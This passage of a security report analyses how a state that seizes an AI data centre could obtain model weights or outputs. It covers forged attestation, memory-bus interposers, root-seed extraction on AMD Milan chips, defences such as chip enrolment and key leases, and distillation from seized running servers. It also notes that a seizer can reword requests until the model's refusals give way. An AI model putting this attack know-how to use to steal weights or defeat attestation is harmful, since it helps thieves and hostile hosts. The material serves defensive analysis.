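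The developer can offer longer leases for public services, written conditions for refusing a renewal, and a second broker in a neutral country that can also renew leases. The second broker would guard against a hasty decision by the developer, but it would also have to refuse renewal after a real seizure, as would a partner that holds a share of a split key. Whatever their terms, the leases protect against the host only if someone outside its reach can let them lapse. A government that cannot accept this would do better to run its essential services on a model whose weights it is free to keep.

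## Forged attestation after TEE.fail and the AMD Milan attack

A heartbeat is hard to fake only while the chips' platform keys stay secret. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers. In May 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an attack on AMD's Milan processors that extracted the secret from which those chips derive their signing keys. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation report for an enclave that does not exist.

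### Watching the memory bus

A server's main memory is on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. An enclave's data travels between the processor and these modules over the memory bus, and it is encrypted to hide it from anyone watching the bus. But server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A watcher can therefore recognise repeated values and build a dictionary linking ciphertexts to their data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, call deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs. Those had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel wanted to support a terabyte on servers.

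Two earlier attacks in 2025 worked on older DDR4 memory. WireTap recorded memory traffic with a passive interposer, a small board placed between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* put its cost at under $1,000 in second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing less than 50 euros that alters signals on the memory bus to reach protected memory. It worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The team warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

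TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5, which newer servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which a host already has. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a three-minute attack, which presumably leaves out the time to build the equipment and prepare the server.

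The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 generation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected. On the Intel machines, the team recovered a platform key by watching a single signing operation, even though Intel's attestation system rated the machines as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for Intel enclaves on any computer. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They then ran two applications, one a front end for a language model, without enclave protection while passing NVIDIA's checks.

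The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They did this on chips with ciphertext hiding, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. They did not report taking AMD's platform key or NVIDIA's. The GPU evidence in their demonstration was genuine but came from somewhere else. They also did not copy a model's weights out of a GPU.

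### The root seed of a Milan chip

AMD designed its attestation so that a flaw in old firmware would not expose the keys of newer firmware. Each chip has a root seed fused into the silicon, and the key that signs its reports depends on both the seed and the firmware version. Versions run from 0 to 255. For one layer of firmware, the calculation is roughly:

seed for version *v* = root seed, hashed 255 − *v* times

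The seed for version 4 takes 251 hashes and the seed for version 3 takes one more. An attacker who breaks version 3 cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 4. Any report the attacker signs will therefore show the old version, and a broker that checks the version will reject it.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root seed in two steps. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's own code on the chip's security processor under old firmware, which yields only the old version's seed. The second, BadFuse, exploits a missing protection around the fuses to get the root seed. With it, Shen and Qin could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released, so even a broker that requires the latest firmware would accept them.

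The attacker must control the host's software, replace the boot firmware and restart the machine, but nobody has to open the server or fit an interposer. Shen and Qin replaced the firmware through the server's management controller, which administrators normally use remotely, so an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to carry out the attack from another country. Shen and Qin give no total time or cost, but the attack needs little beyond the server, and they have published the code.

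Shen and Qin tested one Milan model, the EPYC 7413. The flaw behind MilanLaunchy affects the whole Milan generation, which was AMD's first with the current form of enclave. The next two generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, check firmware more strictly, which blocks the first part of the attack. They did not show whether the second part would work on those chips if an attacker found another way to run code on the security processor.

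A broker that accepts any genuine AMD processor is exposed to the Milan attack even if the data centre uses newer chips, because the attacker chooses which processor to present. Few developers would choose Milan for a new AI campus, and the machine on which Gu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 already had processors from the generation after Milan.

### What a forged report gets from the broker

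Suppose the broker for the hypothetical facility of 100 servers releases the data key to any genuine chip that reports the approved measurement. The host buys a vulnerable server, keeps it in another building and extracts its platform key. An ordinary program then sends the broker a forged enclave report containing the broker's nonce, the approved measurement and a public key the program created. The measurement is not secret because every genuine enclave reports it. The extracted key makes the report's signature valid, so the broker encrypts the data key to the program's public key. The program can then decrypt the data key and save it to disk.

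One such release is enough to expose the weights, because all 100 servers share a data key. No lease binds the program that now has the key. The broker's log would show only one extra start, from a chip that passed every check.

Requiring GPU evidence as well adds limited protection against a forged processor report. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU's confidential mode needs a processor with Intel's or AMD's enclave technology. A GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is in the right state, but not which machine it is in. The broker relies on trusted software in the enclave to show that the GPU belongs to the machine requesting the key. If the processor's report is forged, that software may not be running, and the attacker can use GPU evidence from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

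Even the best forged report gets no keys from a remote broker once the developer learns of a seizure and stops all releases. Forged attestation is most useful to a host that prepares quietly before a takeover, or one that coerces staff and leaves everything running. It is also useful against a broker inside the building, which keeps applying its last policy after the host cuts the links. Restricting release to chips the developer has recorded would block forgeries that rely on a server bought elsewhere, but the host also has the recorded chips in the facility.

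The Milan result also threatens keys sealed on disk, since a sealing key can be derived from the same secret used to sign attestation reports. Anyone with the root seed could probably recompute the sealing key and decrypt the file without running the approved software or contacting a broker. Shen and Qin did not test this, but a developer who seals weight keys on Milan machines should assume it would work.

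### Reading secrets from a running enclave

An attacker who can read a running enclave can take keys from it without deceiving the broker. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network whose participating machines all keep one shared master key in Intel enclaves. They watched the memory of one running enclave, extracted its private key and used that to get the master key. This did not require the machine's platform key, though they could also have forged a report and asked the network for the master key. The hypothetical facility has the same weakness, since any one of its 100 enclaves could leak the shared data key.

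The evidence that an attacker can steal cryptographic keys from the processor's memory is much stronger than the evidence that they can copy a whole model from it. The dictionary method works on data that repeats or that the attacker can guess. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so each block holds 16 weights at one byte per weight. A block has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to build a dictionary for arbitrary weights. However, a thief needs only one small key to decrypt the copy of the weights on the disk.

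TEE.fail extracted signing keys and key-exchange keys from running enclaves, but did not directly extract a model's data key. However, a key-exchange key can protect the broker's reply to an enclave, which contains the data key. A host that kept a copy of that reply and then obtained the enclave's private key could decrypt the data key.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a software attack on AMD servers that gives a hostile host full read and write access to an enclave's main memory. It can also forge attestation reports, and the researchers reported a 100% success rate. The host has to interfere while the server boots, so the attack would not suit someone who seizes a data centre and wants to keep an existing enclave running.

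*TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack on running Intel enclaves that does not require reading encrypted memory. The host observes side effects of the shared hardware and can learn from them about users' questions to a language model. This is a serious problem for customers, but it does not give the host the weights.

#### Memory inside the GPU package

During normal service, most of the decrypted weights are in the GPUs. An H100's main memory is sealed in the same package as its processor, so there is no module to unplug and no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package and probe the memory, which they consider technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. A state with a good laboratory and 800 seized GPUs could risk destroying some, but each failed attempt would also lose the weights in that GPU. None of these experiments read weights directly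 out of the package.

An attacker who got that far with an H100 would find the weights unencrypted. The evidence on the newer Blackwell generation conflicts. *CloakLM* (2026) treats Blackwell like its predecessor, with access controls around the memory but no encryption in it, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as an improvement in the B100, a Blackwell chip, but did not test one. NVIDIA encrypts traffic to the memory of another Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, but that memory is outside the package, where an interposer might reach it, so its encryption is not good evidence about the larger data-centre chips. A developer should probably plan as if weights in those chips' memory are readable until NVIDIA clearly says whether the exact chip encrypts it.

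The enclave on the main processor is an easier way in. Gu and colleagues point out that this enclave configures the GPU and holds the sensitive code and data before sending them to it, so compromising the enclave also undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker who could run code inside the enclave might instruct the GPU to send the weights back. A passive interposer cannot do that alone because it only records traffic. An attack that can also write to the enclave's memory comes closer, but none of the published demonstrations copied a model's weights out of an H100.

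#### Fitting the device before the seizure

The timing of an attack matters as much as its price. An interposer goes between a memory module and its slot, and on an ordinary server somebody has to switch the machine off to fit it. Soldiers who arrive with interposers would therefore destroy the running enclave they wanted to read. A remote broker can then refuse to release the key again, but a local broker or a sealed key would let the host restart the enclave with the interposer in place.

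A host could avoid this by having a technician fit the devices during routine repairs months earlier. The enclaves would then start normally and receive the key while the devices recorded the traffic. A lease of 24 hours, or even one hour, would give little protection against an attack that takes minutes. Pausing an enclave to avoid its deadline would not help the host much if the device is passive, because a paused enclave sends nothing across the bus.

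A better-equipped attacker might be able to connect probes to a running board. Nobody has shown this for TEE.fail, but a developer should not assume that the attack will always require a restart.

### What switching a machine off destroys

Switching off a server destroys the keys generated for the current session but leaves the secrets in its silicon. According to Asad and colleagues, the memory key of an AMD virtual machine comes from a hardware random number generator, so the host cannot recover an old key by starting the same software again. Platform keys survive a shutdown because they come from fuses in both AMD's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs.

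| Secret or data | Where it is | After the power goes off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory key of the virtual machine | Main processor | Gone |
| Data key in use by the enclave | Main memory, encrypted | Unreadable without the memory key |
| Session keys shared by the processor and the GPU | Both sides of the connection | Gone |
| Decrypted weights | GPU memory, unencrypted on an H100 | They fade, usually quickly |
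| Platform keys | Fuses in the processors and GPUs | Intact |
| Encrypted weights and any sealed keys | Disk | Intact |

Memory chips can retain their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, and for longer if cooled. This hardly helps a thief with main memory, because what remains is ciphertext and its key is gone. The weights in an H100's memory are a better target because they are unencrypted, but the thief would have to open the package and read them before they faded. Switching the GPU back on in the normal way leads to a reset that clears the memory.

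With a remote broker, losing power is therefore one of the better outcomes for the developer. But the host can still work on the platform keys for as long as it likes, because the fuses keep their contents without power and a failed attempt on one chip leaves many others. The Milan attack's restarts erase the server's memory, but the root seed it recovers could still help the host open a sealed key or deceive a broker that had not stopped releasing keys.

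### What the chip makers have fixed

Intel and AMD say the interposer attacks fall outside the protection they promise for their enclaves, though they do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel repeated this position after TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to Battering RAM, offers no fix because the attack requires access to the motherboard. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same answer to TEE.fail.

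Schneier objects that attackers with physical access are exactly the ones secure enclaves are supposed to stop. Calling an attack out of scope does not make it harder for a host that has seized the building. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the developer cannot expect a patch to protect servers already in the building.

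In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first part of the Milan work a legacy attack that it dealt with in 2021, and notes that the attack is impossible on newer firmware. That is correct for a machine running the newer firmware, but Shen and Qin found that the chip's permanent startup code will still load the old version, and a hostile host decides which version to install. The 2021 fix protected attestation for a while by raising the firmware version, which left the attacker with a seed for the old one, but BadFuse removed that protection.

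When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy. That dependence does little to protect a developer, since a host that controls a Milan chip can carry out both attacks. The sensible response is to stop releasing weight keys to Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

AMD sometimes releases fixes for attacks that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an AMD bulletin, covers a physical attack, also reported by Shen, that could run an attacker's code on the security processor. It affects Milan and the two generations after it. AMD began to release fixes in November 2025 and published the bulletin in August 2026. The bulletin shows that the newer chips' security processors have had a flaw similar in kind to the one that the Milan attack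 starts from. AMD does not claim in it that an attacker could extract a root seed this way, so the bulletin is not evidence that the full Milan attack works on newer chips.

On Milan, the fix left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a broker that checks only that number cannot detect whether a machine has been patched. AMD lists a separate status bit that shows whether the fix is installed. A broker should require that bit on the newer generations too, although an attacker who already has a chip's signing key can forge the bit along with the rest of the attestation.

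Flaws that can be exploited with software alone are handled more conventionally, with firmware updates. AMD (2026) issued updates in May for a flaw that could let an administrator run code on the security processor. The developer can make such updates a condition of releasing the key, so the host must install them before the broker will let the model start again.

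## Releasing keys only to enrolled chips

Enrolment stops an attacker from choosing which processor to present to the broker. The developer records the identity of every processor and GPU while it can still inspect the machines, and the broker releases keys only to chips on that list. The broker therefore rejects a report forged with a key from somebody else's Milan server, even though the signature is valid.

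Blockchain networks that rely on enclaves took a similar approach after the attacks of 2025. Every network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer in that field.

### Recording the chips

If each of the hypothetical facility's 100 servers has two processors and eight GPUs, there are 1,000 chips to record. The machine that Gu and colleagues tested has these numbers of chips, as does one that NVIDIA lists as a validated configuration.

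An engineer could start each server with its network cable unplugged, send its chips a fresh nonce and store the signed replies. With the cable plugged in, a server could forward the nonce to a machine elsewhere and return that machine's reply. Proof of Cloud, an industry alliance, already checks machines by hand, with witnesses who confirm that a named provider controls the hardware. zkVerify (2025), which verifies proofs for the alliance, describes prepared scripts, random challenges and hashes of the results for cross-checking. As of December 2025 the alliance had yet to check a sixth machine, so checking 100 servers would be a large job by comparison.

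Enrolment cannot show what happened to a chip before it was enrolled. If somebody extracted its platform key before the engineer arrived, the developer would add a compromised chip to its list. It is safer to record the chips at the factory or in the developer's own warehouse, guard them in transit, and check at the site that the same ones arrived.

### The identifiers in attestation evidence

| Chip maker | Identifier | Does it change? |
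| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | A chip ID in the attestation report and the chip's certificate | No, although the signing key changes with the firmware |
| Intel | A platform provisioning ID in the certificate, and a newer platform instance ID | Yes, after a factory reset |
| NVIDIA | A certificate for an identity key fused into each GPU | No, although the key that signs reports changes with the firmware |

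Asad and colleagues explain that some cloud providers dislike exposing which chip a customer is using, so AMD also offers them a signing key whose certificate leaves out the chip ID. A broker that enrols chips has to refuse reports signed with that key.

Intel issues certificates for a whole platform, and a server with several processors must first register a file called a platform manifest. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced a tool that extracts the platform instance ID from manifests, certificates or attestation reports. It also extracts a registration ID for each processor. Unlike the platform's ID, this ID is permanent, so the developer should record both. A reset would then lock the server out until somebody enrolled it again, but the developer could tell that its processors were the same.

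### Tying a processor to its GPUs

The processor and the GPUs each sign their own evidence. IETF's *Intel profile* (2025) describes this as normal for a complex machine, which may contain several roots of trust. The developer therefore needs a way to check that the pieces belong together, and existing features allow one:

1. The enclave opens an encrypted session with each of its eight GPUs.
2. It passes the broker's nonce to the GPUs, and each returns a signed report.
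3. It hashes the eight reports together with the nonce and its own new public key, and puts the result in the free 64 bytes of the processor's report.
4. The broker checks the signatures, recalculates the hash, and looks for one entry in its list that contains this processor and these eight GPUs.
5. If it finds one, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key.

The processor's signature proves only that the enclave had those eight GPU reports. An attacker with the processor's platform key could still borrow GPU evidence, as the TEE.fail team did. With paired entries, that evidence would have to come from the eight GPUs recorded with that processor. This restriction is a serious obstacle for a thief outside the building, but not for the host, who can detach a GPU from one enclave and attach it to another.

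An attacker who stole a GPU's identity key could imitate that GPU and would probably receive the weights that a genuine enclave meant for it, which in this facility is about an eighth of the model. TEE.fail did not obtain such a key.

### Proof of Cloud

A list of chips does not show where they are. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a protocol for showing that an enclave is running in a known provider's data centre. The alliance plans to use the protocol for a later tier of its checks.

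The protocol uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a server started and signs that record. The cloud provider issues a certificate for each TPM in its buildings. The attack that worries Rezabek and colleagues is a host that runs the enclave in its own laboratory and forwards every TPM request to an honest server in a real data centre. Both signatures would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. The strict version of the protocol, for servers whose operator installs its own hypervisor, prevents this as follows:

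1. As the server starts, its TPM records measurements of the firmware and host operating system. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology adds measurements of the hypervisor and of a virtual TPM, a program that provides TPM functions to a virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration. The physical TPM signs a statement about that key.
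3. The enclave puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks that both sets of evidence are fresh, that the hash matches, and that the TPM's record agrees with the enclave's measurements.

The provider's certificate for the TPM identifies the machine. Matching measurements cannot do this, since two servers with identical software produce identical values.

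Rezabek and colleagues timed each step 500 times. On Google Cloud, a statement from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, an enclave attestation about 0.05, and comparing the records another 0.2, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and attestation on their own server took 1.1, so the same steps there would take nearly two seconds. That is still a short delay for a server that renews its lease once an hour.

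Availability is a bigger practical problem. Of the five cloud providers they compared, only Google offered everything needed for both versions of the protocol. AMD's enclaves also lack the registers that the comparison needs for measuring software after launch, which rules out servers like the one Gu and colleagues tested.

Under the protocol, the verifier must trust the provider to guard its hardware and issue certificates honestly, but not to run honest software. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that tampering would damage the provider's reputation and future revenue, but that would hardly deter a state that had seized the building. Their security proof also excludes physical attacks.

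### Ownership endorsements and public registries

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, describes a simpler scheme from Intel. A platform ownership endorsement is a signed statement that the platform with a given instance ID belongs to a named owner. A verifier compares that ID with the one in the attestation evidence. The cloud provider or another issuer signs the statement, rather than Intel, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust that issuer.

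Intel's tool gives endorsements a default lifetime of five years, though Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period short. The scheme has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Instead, an issuer can revoke its signing certificate, which cancels every endorsement that depends on that certificate, or the operator can reset the platform so that it gets a new ID. After a seizure, the developer could not rely on the operator to reset it.

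Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a colluding operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and it would keep passing attestation until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. The TPM protocol has a similar weakness, because the TPM moves with the server. Rezabek and colleagues assume that somebody clears the sensitive keys from hardware that leaves the building.

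Google keeps a public registry for its Intel hosts. Before the registry, anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce evidence that looked as if it came from Google. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, a verifier now takes the platform provisioning ID from the evidence and checks with a single web request whether the machine belongs to Google. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to verify which virtual machine instance they are using.

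### What the list stops and what it misses

Enrolment works well against a thief who has a chip from elsewhere. It also lets the developer revoke access for one machine at a time. If someone steals three of 100 servers, the developer can remove those three from the list and keep the other 97 running. A broker that checked only measurements could not distinguish the stolen servers from the rest, since all 100 run the same software.

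The list does not protect against a platform key extracted from an enrolled chip, because reports forged with that key would carry the chip's enrolled identity. After a seizure, the host has all 1,000 enrolled chips and can attack whichever is weakest. The developer's best response is to remove the whole site from the list, so that the broker refuses keys and renewals for any report carrying the identity of a chip there, whether the report is genuine or forged. This works only if the broker is beyond the host's reach.

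A location proof would still be true after a seizure, and a provider under the host's control would have no reason to withdraw it. In Abu Dhabi, that provider would presumably be G42. It can also be hard to tell when a provider has been legally compelled. The essay on permissionless TEEs gives the example of American national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023.

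An issuer outside the country is more useful. Google could remove a seized site from its registry. Bronk and colleagues allow the issuer and the owner to be different organisations, so the developer could sign the endorsements itself and let each expire after a day. The endorsements would then be an enrolment list in another format, with expiry dates that work much like a lease.

Proof of Cloud would still be useful alongside a developer's own list, because it also checks the hypervisor. A host that installed a modified hypervisor to spy on an enclave could no longer use the virtual TPM's signing key. The check is most useful before a seizure, when the host is trying to keep its preparations secret.

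### One key or a hundred

The broker already encrypts each reply for a particular enclave, but in the hypothetical facility every reply contains the same data key. The developer could instead encrypt 100 copies of the weights under 100 different keys. In a third arrangement, ten servers run each copy of the model together, and each server holds a tenth of the weights under its own key. The table shows what an attacker gets under each arrangement by extracting one enrolled processor's platform key and using it to obtain a data key from the broker.

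| Arrangement | What the stolen data key opens | What the attacker can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared key | Every encrypted copy, including any taken from a backup | The whole model |
| A separate key for each server | That server's copy only | The whole model |
| Ten servers per model, each with its own key | One server's tenth of the weights | A tenth of the model |

Encrypting each complete copy of the weights with its own key does little against a host that has every file, but it helps if the thief has only the data key, or has a copy of the weights from another server. It also lets the developer trace a leaked key to the machine it came from. The main drawback is the time needed to move the data. One encrypted copy is 500 gigabytes and takes under seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but 100 different copies take about 11 hours. An on-site enclave could do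 the re-encryption instead, but it would then hold all 100 keys.

Of these arrangements, only splitting the model reduces what a single extraction exposes. The attacker must succeed against ten processors, one for each tenth of the weights. That could stop a technician who has one evening with one server, but it would only delay a state that holds the building, since the tenth extraction should be much easier than the first. Splitting the model also makes the service more fragile, because a crash of one server interrupts the other nine in its group.

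### Duplicate requests and limits on releases

A remote broker can check whether a chip seems to be in two places at once. Suppose server 37 is running normally when a forged report with its identity arrives and requests the key. If the broker answers immediately, it will detect the problem only when the real enclave renews its lease, up to an hour after it has released the key. It would do better to hold every new request from a recently active chip for an hour. If the old enclave renews in that time, the broker refuses the request and raises an alarm. With about one restart a day, this delay takes up one of the facility's 2,400 daily server-hours.

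Rezabek and colleagues suggest a shared version of this check, a public log of TPM attestation keys in which anyone could spot the same attestation key being used in two enclaves. A developer with one broker does not need a public log because it sees every request for its own key.

A limit on key releases gives another warning. Each server restarts about once in 100 days, so the broker could allow each chip one release a day and require a person's approval for any more. If restarts were random, some server in the facility would need a second release on the same day only about once every 200 days. Crashes tend to come in clusters, especially after a repair, so second releases would be needed more often than that.

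A patient host can get past both checks, although they catch a hurried one. It switches off server 37, waits, and sends one forged request that looks like an ordinary restart. The forged program can then send the hourly renewals itself. Once it has the weights, it can also run the model on other hardware and answer users' questions, so the server appears to the developer to be working normally. Because the attacker needs only one release, any limit on releases that prevented this would also stop the server from restarting.

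### Replacing failed parts

If, for illustration, 5% of the chips fail each year, the facility needs about 50 replacements a year, or roughly one a week. After each GPU replacement, the server cannot get a key until somebody updates its entry in the list. The developer could send an engineer every time, but it would be cheaper to record a batch of spare chips before shipping them and activate each one when a repair needs it. The spares would have to stay in tamper-evident packaging because they would be in the host's storeroom for months.

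The developer should take a chip off the list of enrolled chips before a technician removes it from the machine. A processor too unreliable for service can still have a working platform key, which a laboratory would have time to extract. If the chip stayed on the list, a host could report a healthy processor as broken, send it to a laboratory and use its identity before anyone updated the list.

A war makes this routine much harder. After a drone strike, dozens of servers may need new parts while the developer's engineers cannot enter the country. The developer could enrol the replacements remotely, but attestation would show only that they are genuine chips, not whether someone had already extracted their keys. If the developer refuses to enrol them, the facility has to run on the enrolled hardware that survived.

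## Seized running enclaves and the distillation campaigns of 2026

A host that leaves the enrolled servers running can query the model in each enclave until the lease runs out, without obtaining a key. This should be easy, because the host's ministries may already be customers, and the host can rewrite the software that checks accounts and limits usage if it runs outside the enclave.

The host's most immediate gain is the use of the model. It can have the model write software, look for security flaws or analyse intelligence, and nobody abroad will read the requests or close the account. The model will still refuse some dangerous requests, because the host cannot alter its weights, but the host can keep rewording a request until one version works.

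This access ends with the lease, but the host keeps the answers and can train another model on them. The campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026 give some idea of how many answers a serious distillation attempt collects.

### What the campaigns collected

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on Claude's answers. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges (each a question and its answer) to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' questions.

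By September, the reported figures were much larger. ThePrint reported that Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that Anthropic counted almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns.

### How fast seized servers could match them

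Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a server writes 10,000 tokens a second and an average exchange takes 2,000, the calculation is:

10,000 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 432,000 exchanges a day

One server would then match the DeepSeek figure in about 8 hours and the Moonshot figure in about 8 days. The hypothetical facility's 100 servers would produce 43 million exchanges during one 24-hour lease, more than twice the February total for all three developers.

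The assumed speed is optimistic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 5,717 tokens a second in confidential mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs while it answered 128 questions at once, with answers of about 2,000 tokens. Speed was still rising as they added simultaneous questions, so a busier server might reach 10,000 tokens a second, but none of their confidential runs did. Confidential mode reduced speed by only about 5%, so it would hardly slow a seizer.

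| Campaign | Exchanges | One server at 10,000 tokens a second | One server at 5,717 | 100 servers at 5,717 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 8 hours | 15 hours | 9 minutes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 8 days | 14 days | 3 hours |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 30 days | 53 days | 13 hours |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 350 days | 611 days | 6 days |

Even the measured speed may be too high for this facility. The model in that test has 229 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them for each token. Asad and Grunseid also ran a model with 397 billion weights, closer to the 500 billion that would fit on one of the facility's servers, and it generated about 770 tokens a second. That test used long inputs, short answers and fewer simultaneous questions, so it probably understates what the server could do. At 770 tokens a second, the facility would still produce 3.3 million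 exchanges a day, about as many as Moonshot's whole campaign.

Exchanges also vary in length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens. At 5,717 tokens a second each, the 100 servers generate 49 billion tokens a day and would match that total in three to eight days. One day's output is more than twice the 20 billion tokens in a dataset that Lambert's team used to fine-tune its own model, Olmo 3.

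Shorter leases reduce the number of exchanges the host could collect, but not to a negligible level. In one hour the facility could produce about a million exchanges, nearly seven times the DeepSeek figure. Without leases, the total would be about 2.5 billion if each server ran for an average of 100 days before a restart.

A host would have little reason to seize a data centre for training data alone, because it can buy the data. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where Chinese users get American models for 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' questions and the models' answers to companies that train models. Seizure would add most to what the host can buy if the building held a model that resellers did not offer, or if the host was taking the building anyway.

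### What the second model learns

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a stronger model's answers:

- **Synthetic data.** The stronger model writes examples for the weaker one to imitate.
- **Reasoning.** The distiller collects the steps the stronger model works through before it answers. Developers usually hide these steps, so the distiller has to trick the model into revealing them.
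- **Data cleaning.** The stronger model finds errors and duplicates in the distiller's own training data.
- **Grading.** The stronger model marks the weaker one's attempts at a task, and the weaker one learns from the marks.

A host with only 24 hours could do the first three if it had already prepared its questions and data, which is a large job. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning dataset at around a million questions and says that finding good ones is often the hardest part. Grading is harder to fit into a day because the weaker model has to produce new attempts as it trains. Lambert also thinks the best models cost too much to use as graders, though a seizer would not be paying for them.

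Distillation produces a different model that has learned some of the first one's skills. The distiller does not get the original weights and still has to supply a model and the computing power to train it. Answers from a stronger model can make a weaker one worse, as Interconnects points out, and finding out which answers help takes research. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, mostly depends on the weaker model's own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace them. Lambert argues in a later post that distillation matters less as developers do more of this training.

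The *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding skills while learning little of the original's safety training. A host that distils a seized model could therefore end up with a weaker model that refuses fewer requests. The brief adds that the outcome depends partly on how much computing power is available for training. A host that has just seized 800 GPUs has a good deal of it, because it can switch off confidential mode once the leases lapse and train its own model on the same chips.

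### How serious a threat it is

CNAS considers distillation a significant strategic threat because it gets around the measures that protect weights and lets Chinese developers catch up faster. It mainly infers that the campaigns helped them, because well-funded companies in a very competitive market would otherwise be making a remarkable mistake. CNAS also cites limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found that distillation improved a model's scores on particular tests. It concedes that nobody has measured the overall effect. A proper test would mean training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

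NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) goes further, naming six companies and treating distillation as the core of their strategy. But its list of sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after the original versions of both. GPT-5 could have helped only with later updates, so the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek first built those models. The US agencies also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

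DeepSeek's case makes it hard to judge the threat by the number of exchanges. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to make a negligible difference to its next model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than the other two and yet makes some of China's most powerful models. But DeepSeek may have collected much more from other American models, so its Claude total does not show that it could build such models without distillation.

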